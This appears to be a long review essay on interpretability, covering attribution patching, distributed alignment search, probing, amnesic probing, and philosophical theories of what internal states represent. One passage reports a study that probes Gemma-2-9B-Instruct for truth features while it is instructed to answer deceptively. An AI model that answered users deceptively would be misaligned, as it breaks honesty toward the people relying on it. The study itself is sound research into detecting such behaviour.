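| Logit difference | 38.9% | 33.1–44.7% | 11.8% |
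| Log-probability | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% | 15.4% |
| Probability | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% | 15.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% | 15.4% |

The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that attribution patching is more accurate for logits. Even if it were, a more accurate estimate of the raw logit would still include the common component. Log-probability and cross-entropy must have the same error because they differ only in sign. According to Zhang and Wang, the error for probability matches theirs because the changes are small enough that all three metrics are almost linear. The match would not hold for larger patches. For example, when a patch adds 2 to the logit of an answer with a probability of 0.30, the gradient estimate is 9% too low for the probability and 51% too high for the log-probability.

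Attribution patching's error varied much more between models and tasks than between metrics. With log-probability as the metric in all fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential heads ranged from 7% to 69%. In GPT-2 small, one head known to help with IOI ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of this error comes from nonlinear functions between the component and the output, so it can be large even when the metric is linear in the logits.

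A method's score also depends on what the evaluation measures. GIM, a variant that changes the backward pass through the softmax inside attention layers, is designed to find connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang instead scored it on the effects of individual heads, and it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that this result does not mean GIM is worse at its intended purpose.

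### Training objectives that inflate the measured effect

An attention head is a fixed part of the network, but some methods use gradients to choose which part to study. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction in a layer's activations so that patching along this direction alone makes the model give the other prompt's answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked why patching along such a direction often has a larger effect than patching the entire activation.

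One study trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models, and measured every effect as a change in the logit difference between the two prompts' answers. Patching the whole of the last activation before the output has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so this total effect gave an exact reference for directions learned there. With the usual cross-entropy objective, patching along the learned direction had more than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When training began from the same directions but used a squared error aimed at the total effect, the median result was 3.0% away from it. The reporting metric was the same both times, so the excess comes mostly from the training objective.

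In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching along one direction changes the logit difference more than patching the whole activation does. Suppose the two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0), and the gradient of the logit difference is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the logit difference by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The two effects add up to 1, but maximizing the effect selects the first direction, which leaves out the negative part. Patching along it also changes the activation's second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts.

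The gap can be much wider in earlier layers. In one test on movie reviews, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. A reader who saw only the 86% might think the model relies heavily on the verb at this layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-activation patching next to every learned effect.

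The metric a benchmark reports determines whether a reader can notice the excess. CausalGym uses log odds, and DAS's published scores there are typically two to three times those of whole-activation patching. RAVEL and MIB, two other benchmarks, mostly report how often the patched model gives the expected answer. That metric can reveal the excess only when whole-activation patching sometimes fails to produce the expected answer. In 317 of the 1,103 cases above, both methods got every test pair right, so their accuracy was identical even though their effects on the logit difference differed.

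## The argument that attribution measures influence and not content

Zhang and Nanda's probability metric missed an attention head that the logit difference detected, although the network was the same in both measurements. Results like this are the basis of an argument about what attribution scores can tell us:

1. With the network and input fixed, the attribution of an internal state changes when the target changes.
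2. What the state represents does not change when an analyst picks another target.
3. Therefore, the attribution of a state is not its representational content.

The argument's first premise is that attribution varies with the target, and its second is that what a state represents does not. Since identical things share all their properties, it follows that attribution and content are different things. The softmax derivatives establish the first premise. The second is more controversial, since some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it.

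### A state that tracks blur

Suppose the last hidden layer of an image classifier has two units. The activation b rises from 0 for a sharp photograph to 1 for a badly blurred one. The activation s is positive if the animal's ears are pointed and negative if they hang down. The logits are 4b + s for cat, 4b − s for dog and 4b for car. For a slightly blurred cat with b = 0.5 and s = 1, the gradients are:

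| Target | b (blur) | s (ears) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | 1 |
| Car logit | 4 | 0 |
| Cat probability | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 |

The cat's logit depends four times as much on b as on s, but the cat's probability doesn't depend on b at all, because b raises every logit equally. But b tracks blur whichever row we compute, because the earlier layers determine how b responds to a photograph and the target only enters the calculation in the backward pass.

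We can also change b's score without changing the target, by adding the same amount to every class's weight on b. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, for language models, that such a shift does not affect the softmax. If we subtract 4 from each class's weight on b, the logits become s, −s and 0. The classifier makes the same predictions and b still tracks blur, but b's score for the cat's logit falls from 4 to 0.

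The example assumes that b represents blur because it tracks blur. In the edited classifier, nothing after b uses it, so someone who thinks content depends on use could say that b no longer represents anything.

### Attribution as evidence about content

A state's attribution can be evidence of its content without being that content, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. It can be evidence even though it depends on the chosen output and metric, just as a temperature reading depends on where one puts the thermometer.

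In the example, s raises the cat's logit, lowers the dog's and doesn't change the car's. We would expect these effects from a unit that responds to ear shape, whiskers or snout length, but a unit that responds to wheels would probably affect the car's logit. The effects of b are less informative, because a unit that raises all the logits equally might track blur, brightness or almost anything else.

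*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this kind of reasoning as a common way to interpret a unit. Researchers alter the unit's activation and look at what else changes, especially in the outputs. The argument above is compatible with this practice as long as researchers don't treat the measured effect as the content itself.

Always using the same target, such as the log-probability of the predicted class, removes the analyst's choice but does not make attribution a measure of content, because an attribution score is only an amount. If b, which responds to blur, and a unit that responds to brightness both score 0, defining a state's content as its attribution for that target gives them the same content.

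The conclusion is nearly trivial for pixels and prompt tokens. These are inputs to the network rather than its representations, so nobody would mistake their attribution scores for what they represent.

The argument matters more for internal components, which may well represent something. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that attribution methods for inputs and for components use the same techniques, including perturbations and gradients. A neuron with the highest score for "cat" doesn't necessarily represent cats. For example, b has the highest score for the cat logit, but it responds to blur.

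### The full Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every state. For the logits of the blur classifier, with the classes in the order cat, dog, car, its column for b is (4, 4, 4) and its column for s is (1, −1, 0). Computing it doesn't require selecting a class, but every entry still measures influence. Dependence on the target is therefore a sign that a score measures influence, but not the reason it does.

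The Jacobian still depends on which outputs we differentiate. If we use the probabilities instead of the logits, b's column becomes (0, 0, 0). A network with a single output, such as a score for image quality, leaves even less to choose, because attributions for any increasing function of that score rank the states in the same order. That ranking still measures influence.

We therefore need a different reason to deny that b's column in the Jacobian is its content. Suppose another unit tracks brightness and also raises every logit by 4. Its column is the same as b's, but the two units respond to different properties of the photograph. The Jacobian does not capture this difference because it describes only the effects of a state, and the units differ in what causes their states.

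### Maps that do not depend on the class

Even if dependence on the target is a sign of influence, a map that is the same for every class does not necessarily show content. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a random network, guided backpropagation produces maps that approximate the input image whichever class one selects. These maps show what is in the photograph, but not what any particular unit stands for.

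If a method gave every component a score of 1, its scores would also be the same for every class, and we would learn nothing about the network from them. According to the second premise, content stays the same when the target changes. But so do many other properties of a state, such as the size of its activation.

### A hidden unit as the target

We can also take the gradient of b itself, rather than of an output, with respect to the pixels. The backward pass then starts at b and skips the later layers, so the result doesn't depend on the logits or the softmax. It shows which pixels influence b on this photograph. This is closer to content than b's effect on a class score, because what a state responds to is a plausible guide to what it represents.

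The attribution still does not determine which cause the state represents. Suppose unit b is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Its gradient will depend on the differences between those pixels whether the lens was out of focus, the camera moved or the street was foggy. The unit might represent poor focus, fog or just low contrast between neighbouring pixels.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields understand representation, gives a similar example from neuroscience. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. If a state represents everything it carries information about, the cell plausibly represents all three.

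Testing many photographs would narrow down what b might represent. If b stayed low in fog but rose when the lens was out of focus, we could rule out fog. But if both raise b, we need a theory of content to decide whether b represents poor focus and misrepresents foggy streets as out of focus, or represents something the two have in common. The gradient can't decide between these, since it shows what drove b in either case.

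### Gradients and causal effects

A gradient measures only one kind of influence. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a network as a causal model in which each layer causes the next. In this model, the *individual causal effect* of setting an input to a new value is the output after the change minus the output before it. Dividing this effect by the size of the change and letting the change shrink towards zero gives the derivative. The same definition works for hidden states.

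The derivative can differ greatly from the effect of a larger change. It can understate that effect in flat regions, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out, but it can also overstate it. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, 1 and 0.9. The gradient is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, because the output then equals the second, while setting both to zero lowers it by 1.

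A feature's effect can also depend on the values of other features. For the function f(*a*, *b*) = *ab* with a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.5 to *a* at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this misleading, because *a* has the same value and baseline in both cases. One can reply that raising *a* from 2 to 3 does change the product more when *b* is 100 than when it is 5.

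They propose the *average causal effect*, which averages over the other inputs. If b were spread evenly between 0 and 100, raising a from 2 to 3 would raise the output by 50 on average. This measure is more general than the gradient, but it still concerns one chosen output. In the blur classifier, raising b from 0 to 1 has an average effect of 4 on the cat's logit and 0 on its probability. The argument therefore applies to average effects as well as gradients.

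### Decodability and intervention effects

Researchers often use a *probe* to find out what information a state carries. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from the state's activations. A property is more *decodable* when the probe predicts it more accurately. A probe for blur would predict it perfectly from b.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the statistical term *estimand*, the quantity a method is meant to estimate, to separate decodability from influence. A probe estimates an association between activations and a concept, while an intervention estimates how a chosen output metric changes when one perturbs the concept's representation. Only the intervention effect depends on the target, because only its definition includes an output metric.

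Decodability is not the same as content either. Joshi and colleagues accept that refusal is decodable from a layer whose activations predict whether the model will refuse a request, but not that the model therefore represents refusal there. The result also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which property to look for and what kind of probe to train. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may mainly detect which word is present and predict the category from that.

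Intervention effects have a similar limit. Adding a certain vector to a model's activations may reliably make it refuse requests, but Joshi and colleagues note that the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They take the claim that a model represents a concept to mean that the concept is a causal variable in the model's computation. This requirement is stricter than tracking a property, and the unused blur unit would not meet it.

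They also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on interpreting model internals. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may simply be conventional in the field.

### Amnesic probing

The argument does not need experiments, but experiments can show whether trained networks contain states like the unused blur unit, which carry information with no measurable effect. In an early study, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained linear probes for several grammatical properties on its final representations. They then removed each property by training a probe, deleting the directions it used, and repeating until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common class.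 Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
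| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not reduce accuracy and barely changed the predictions (the KL divergence from the originals was 0.01). Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at this point.

In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. Information about phrase boundaries may therefore have a small effect on predictions when the word is masked.

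Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. They tested only six properties, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that the original removal method deletes much more than the intended property. In the paper's rerun, the method removed 765 directions to erase fine part of speech, which left word prediction accuracy at 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions left it even lower, at 4.9%. A more precise method removed only 45 directions and left accuracy at 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. Part of speech therefore matters for word prediction, but much less than the original result suggests.

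Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable. Deleting too much would normally make an effect look larger, so it is unlikely to explain why removing phrase boundaries had no effect.

### Why a null result can mislead

Deleting too little can hide an effect. In many studies, researchers delete only the one direction a probe found and, if the output does not change, conclude that the model does not use the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this method on small sequence models that tracked quantities such as the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

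Jiang explains this with a state that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. If the model uses the second copy, its output doesn't change, even though that output depends entirely on y.

In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy on the task by 0.02%. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could do better than chance, the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the same task. Elazar and colleagues had also repeated the removal until their probes failed, so this objection does not apply to their result on phrase boundaries, though a copy that only a nonlinear probe could detect might have remained.

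This argument affects how we should read *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which studied six Pythia language models at eight stages of training. After only 1,000 training steps, a linear probe could read its target property almost perfectly in models of every size. But adding a vector along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answer worse in four and better in one.

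Xun interprets this as information becoming readable before it has a causal role. However, the models may have used the same information along other directions. Xun acknowledges that the null results do not rule out steering, and describes the experiment as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing.

### Clearer cases of unused information

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a token, along with a classification token. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained one to count the objects in simple images. They tested whether probes could decode the count from each kind of token, and whether patching a token's activation from one image into another changed the predicted count.

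| Token | Layers | Count decodable? | Patching changes the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying one object's token from an image with two objects into an image with one could change the prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the same kind of patch had no effect, even though the object tokens now contained accurate information about the count.

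Jiang's objection is weaker here because Huang and Chang replaced the token's whole activation instead of one direction. The null result also has a simple explanation at the end of the network. In a standard vision transformer, the output layer takes only the classification token as input, so the final activation of an object token cannot affect any class score. Every derivative in that activation's column of the Jacobian is zero, so no choice of target would change its attribution, even though the count can be decoded from it.

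A null result in one layer may not hold in another. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) replaced the part of a model's state that lies outside its own readout with the same part from recordings with a different emotion. For one model and dataset, the effect of the replacement was near zero at layer 16, peaked at layer 20 and weakened closer to the output.

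### Comparing a probe with a gradient

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with gradient attribution. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements and instructed it to answer deceptively. They then broke its activations down with a method that learns 16,384 features and describes each activation using a small number of them. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits.

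Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe relied on were still not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe had a small effect, changing 6% of answers compared with 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

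Part of the gap comes from how features were ranked for the probe. The ranking used only the probe's weights, so a feature could rank highly even if it was rarely active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Removing the top 16 features changed 6.1% of answers under this ranking, and 17.6% when the ranking also took activations into account.

The small effects also depend on the target. Removing the 16 features that ranked highest by weight produced a KL divergence of 0.05, about half as much as removing the shared features. Removing random features produced almost none. Some features with little effect on the choice between "True" and "False" may therefore have more influence on the rest of the model's predictions.

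## Whether representational content is independent of outputs

The argument against treating attribution as content depends on the premise that what a state represents stays the same when an analyst picks another target. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content, and in several theories the system's outputs help determine it. We therefore need to check the premise against each kind of theory.

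### Vehicle and content

A representation has a *vehicle*, which does the representing, and a *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* introduces the philosophy of representation to people who study the insides of neural networks, and applies this distinction to image classifiers. In a classifier, the vehicle may be a unit's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content may be fur or a dog's head. Researchers often blur the two by using "feature" both for what a network detects and for the part that detects it.

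The premise is about content, but the gradient with respect to the blur unit b is about a vehicle (the unit that carries the content), since one can compute the gradient without knowing that b tracks blur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Outputs could matter to only one of these questions. For example, someone might hold that b must affect something to represent anything, but that it represents blur because blur raises it. On that view, removing all of b's effects would leave it without content, but redirecting them would not change what it represents.

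### Causal and informational theories

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of this idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Resemblance cannot be what makes it a picture of her, since it looks equally like Trudy.

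Fred Dretske's version of 1981 replaces causes with information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that two variables carry about each other as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half of all photographs are blurred, and a unit is on for 90% of the blurred ones and 10% of the sharp ones. Before we look at the unit, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph is blurred. Afterwards there are 0.47 bits, so the unit carries 0.53 bits of information about blur.

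This calculation does not involve the outputs. The unit would carry the same information even if the later layers computed something else or ignored it. On an informational theory, the premise therefore holds in a stronger form than the argument needs, because the unit's content stays the same when the later layers change as well as when the target changes.

The main difficulty for these theories is explaining error. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, starts from the observation that beliefs can be true or false. A theory of content must therefore allow a state to be wrong. Suppose a mental state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs when they see a fox in poor light. We would like to say that they mistook the fox for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "dog or fox", and they made no mistake. This is the *disjunction problem*.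 In the same way, if a badly focused lens and fog both raise b, then b represents "poor focus or fog" and can never misrepresent a foggy street as out of focus.

One response is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the content might then be "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Normal conditions also don't rule out intermediate causes, such as the dog's image on the retina. Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, is that foxes cause the mental state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. No solution is generally accepted.

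The disjunction problem does not refute the premise, because a state that represents "poor focus or fog" does so whichever target we differentiate. But it makes informational theories weak support for the premise, because they make content independent of the outputs without determining what that content is.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the claim that large models are converging on one representation of reality. The evidence for this claim comes from comparing which inputs produce similar activations in each model. Landau and Keren object that even if two models group inputs the same way, this doesn't tell us what any state in either model represents.

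### Teleosemantic theories

Teleosemantic theories use function to explain error. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, functions come from history. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* gives the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

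Millikan also distinguishes the producer of a sign from its *consumer*, the animal or subsystem that responds to it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, illustrates the difference with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A leopard alarm makes the monkeys run into trees, an eagle alarm makes them look up, and a snake alarm makes them look down. On the teleosemantic analysis, the listeners' behaviour determines what each call represents, and a call is true in circumstances where the response to it helps the monkeys survive.

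On this theory, representational content depends on outputs, but not on which aspect of an output someone measures. If monkeys had always looked up on hearing the leopard call, and had survived eagles by doing so, the call would represent eagles. But a biologist does not change what the call represents by measuring how fast the monkeys run instead of how high they climb.

Neural networks have no biological ancestors. Landau and Keren compare them to Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a human being, created by accident in a lightning strike. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history, so on Millikan's theory his states have no content. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory agrees that they have none when he is created, but allows them to acquire content as he learns from success and failure. A network's states could acquire content through training in the same way.

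If training helps determine a network's representational content, so may the choice of which loss to compute from its outputs. Two networks trained on the same photographs with different losses might represent different things. But the training loss affects content by changing the weights, whereas an analyst chooses the target of an attribution after training, without changing the weights.

The blur unit, b, is a doubtful case on this view. It raises every logit equally, so the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to b is zero. As long as b's output weights stay equal, training on that loss cannot adjust the earlier layers to make b a better or worse detector of blur. If b tracks blur only as a by-product, it has no function and represents nothing on a teleosemantic theory, although it represents blur on an informational theory. Neither conclusion depends on the target.

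In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) reject both kinds of theory. They object that a state's history lies outside the system and so cannot explain what the system does now. In their view, a system represents something only if it can discover its own mistakes. Someone who mistakes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty and discovers the error by tasting them. A feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has no such expectations. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they say, it has correctly detected wrinkles and made no mistake from its own perspective.

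If they are right, the hidden units of an ordinary image classifier have no content, and the premise is true of those units only because they have no content that could vary. But their condition may be too strict, because it would also deny representations to an animal that is good at telling flies from leaves but never finds out about its mistakes.

### Causal-role theories

A third family of theories derives content from a state's place in a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task in which a child sees two shapes and two faces. The child has to say whether the relation between the shapes, same or different, matches the relation between the faces' expressions. A simple circuit solves the task with three variables:

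- B₁ is 1 if the two shapes are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the two faces have the same expression, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues take the contents of the inputs and the answer as given, and ask why B₂ represents sameness of expression. B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit uses that information to compute the answer. B₂ can also be wrong. If someone forces B₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling, the circuit gives the wrong answer.

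A neural network that implements this circuit inherits these contents. Geiger and colleagues construct one such network by hand, in which two hidden units compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃), where x₃ and x₄ encode the two expressions. Both units are zero exactly when the expressions match. The units represent "same expression" only together.

B₂'s role depends partly on the answer C. If C copied B₁, the circuit would not use B₂, and B₂ would no longer meet the conditions for representing anything. But B₂'s content is distinct from its effect on C. Changing B₂ from 0 to 1 changes the answer from 0 to 1 when the shapes are the same, and from 1 to 0 when they are different. The effect on a fixed target therefore changes sign between inputs, although B₂ = 1 means "same expression" for all of them.

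These theories face their own difficulty because we can describe one system as performing many computations. Geiger and colleagues consider a second circuit that computes the answer directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for whether the faces match, but we can recover one by comparing the answer with B₁. They also discuss a proof that a network meeting modest conditions implements every algorithm for its task, if we allow mappings of any complexity between the network and the algorithm. If implementing an algorithm were enough for representation, the network would have the contents of all these algorithms at once.

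They reply by accepting the loose definition of implementation but denying that every implementation explains the system well. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do with new inputs, and which explanation is good depends partly on what we want to explain. This weakens the premise, because researchers with different aims might assign different contents to the same state.

Researchers still cannot freely choose what content to assign to an internal state. If a child's internal state represents sameness in general, and not just sameness of facial expression, it should also take the value for "same" when the child sees two arrows that both point up. The child's performance on arrows tests this, and choosing another output metric does not change the result.

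### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels in how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. Each suits different research, so they do not rank the levels.

| Level | When a state represents something | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | The state depends statistically on it | Heart rate represents excitement |
| 2. Usable | The information is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both | A linear decoder can read object categories from activity in the visual cortex |
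| 3. Used | The state has a causal role in what the system does | Stimulating a motion-sensitive brain area changes a monkey's judgement of direction |

Only Level 3 requires the state to have effects. Baker and colleagues say that researchers at this level think of content more in terms of a state's normal effects than its causes. Activation patching is a Level 3 test because it measures such effects.

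Baker and colleagues distinguish two senses of "use". A system may use a state to shape its outward behaviour, or one subsystem may use a state to affect another. For instance, neurons involved in working memory may hold information that turns out not to be needed. The memory system has still used that information, even though it never affects behaviour.

The two senses can lead to different conclusions about the blur unit. If the original classifier's behaviour is the label it assigns, b affects the logits but not the behaviour. Whether b represents anything might therefore seem to depend on whether we choose logits or probabilities, just as its attribution does.

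Whether b influences behaviour depends on which of these numbers have further effects. If the classifier only passes on a label, b has no influence, even if an analyst differentiates a logit. But b does have an influence if a second program rejects photographs with unusually high raw logits, even if the analyst differentiates a probability.

Having an effect is also not enough for a state to represent something. Yetman lists four conditions that together suffice for a state R of a system to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The second condition, *exploitability*, means that the system can make its behaviour depend on R in a way that fits R's content. For example, a person can exploit a map of Toronto by navigating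 with it. Using the map to soak up spilled milk also has an effect, but that effect doesn't involve the city's layout.

An attribution score does not show whether a unit's effect on an output depends on what the unit represents. The blur unit scores highly for the cat logit, but its effect there has little to do with representing blur, because it does not make the classifier treat blurred photographs differently.

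In Yetman's account, behaviour helps to narrow down content. A map carries information about the ink at the factory where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does nothing related to ink that depends on the map. The behaviour does not have to be successful. If a traveller always aligns the map's compass rose the wrong way round, they will reliably get lost, but the map's content will be the same.

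Yetman also objects to Harding's earlier definition of representation as relative to a task. A single map explains how its owner gets between any two points in Toronto, but it couldn't explain this if it represented the streets only relative to a particular trip. If a state keeps its content across tasks, that content cannot change merely because an analyst examines a different output of the same system.

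### Dependence on use and dependence on the analyst

Content may depend on how a system uses a state without depending on which number an analyst differentiates. Changing the later layers alters the system, and so may alter how it uses the state. Changing the target alters only the calculation that the analyst performs. The theories give different answers about the first kind of change and nearly the same answer about the second:

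| Theory | Does content change if we alter the later layers? | Does content change if we choose another target? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational | No | No |
| Teleosemantic | Not immediately, but perhaps after further training | No |
| Causal-role | Yes, if the state's role changes | No, for a given description of the computation |

On a teleosemantic theory, altering the later layers does not immediately change the state's content, because it does not change the state's history. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood. If training continues and the altered network comes to use the state in a new way, the state can acquire a new function and content.

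The premise should be that a state's content does not change with the choice of target as long as the network, its history and the systems that use the state stay the same. The broader claim that content is independent of outputs is false on teleosemantic and causal-role theories. The narrower claim is enough for the argument, because the network and the input are also fixed in the first premise.

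### Two consumers of one state

Even the narrower claim is hard to defend when two subsystems use one state differently. Suppose a roadside camera has a unit b whose activation is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values. One connection runs from b to a motor that adjusts the lens, and another runs to a sign that warns drivers of fog. The engineers kept both connections because the motor usually improved the picture and the sign usually lit up in fog.

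Let the motor's speed be 2b. The sign also uses a humidity reading h, and the logit for showing the warning is 3b + 2h − 4. With b = 1 and h = 1, the logit is 1 and the probability of a warning is 0.73. The scores for b, with its content as a consumer-based theory would assign it, are:

| Target | Gradient for b | Consumer | What b represents for that consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor speed | 2 | Motor | Poor focus |
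| Warning logit | 3 | Sign | Fog |
| Warning probability | 0.59 | Sign | Fog |

On a foggy day with a well-focused lens, b is high. The sign correctly warns of fog, but the motor needlessly starts to adjust the lens. If b had a single content, it would be right if that content were "fog" but wrong if it were "poor focus". *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists this kind of case among the challenges for teleological theories, which must explain how functions determine content when one thing has several functions.

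One solution is to give b a single content for both consumers, such as "low contrast between neighbouring pixels". Then b is accurate on the foggy day, and the motor's needless adjustment is what Baker and colleagues call misuse, where a later part of the system responds badly to accurate information. But b can then hardly ever be wrong, so we lose much of the explanation of error that made functions attractive.

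Alternatively, content could be relative to the consumer, so that b represents poor focus to the motor and fog to the sign. Baker and colleagues allow for something like this, noting that systems often reuse representations for new purposes, as when a network trained for one task learns another, and that there may then be several correct answers to what a state is for.

If content is relative in this way, b represents poor focus to the motor and fog to the sign at the same time. An analyst who differentiates the motor's speed is studying the first consumer, and one who differentiates the warning is studying the second, so choosing a target can resemble choosing a content. But b still represents fog to the sign while the analyst is studying the motor. Moving from the warning's logit to its probability lowers the score from 3 to 0.59 without changing the consumer. The premise therefore holds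 only in a narrower form, that a state's content *for a given consumer* does not vary with the target.

The logits of an ordinary classifier are best treated as parts of one consumer, because they compete in a single softmax to produce a single label, and the label is what can be right or wrong. Calling each logit a separate consumer because it has its own weights on the last hidden layer stretches the idea too far. On that view, moving from the cat logit to the dog logit would always change the consumer.

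Even if we counted the logits separately, their contents need not differ. In the blur classifier, the ear unit s raises the cat's logit and lowers the dog's, but in both cases the network responds to the shape of the ears. The claim is more plausible for a network that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, since each decision can succeed or fail independently.

### The choice of property in a probe

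A critic might reply that methods for studying content also depend on the analyst, who must choose the property a probe looks for. Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 research in general depends on the scientist's assumptions about which tasks matter. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces also responds to electrical outlets that look like faces. This is a misrepresentation if the area's task is to recognise people, but if we assume no task, the area represents faces and face-like objects. Nothing at Level 2 determines which description to use.

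The usual reply is that choosing to probe for one property doesn't change the result for another. If one probe reads blur from a layer with 95% accuracy and another reads brightness with 60% accuracy, both results are true of the same layer.

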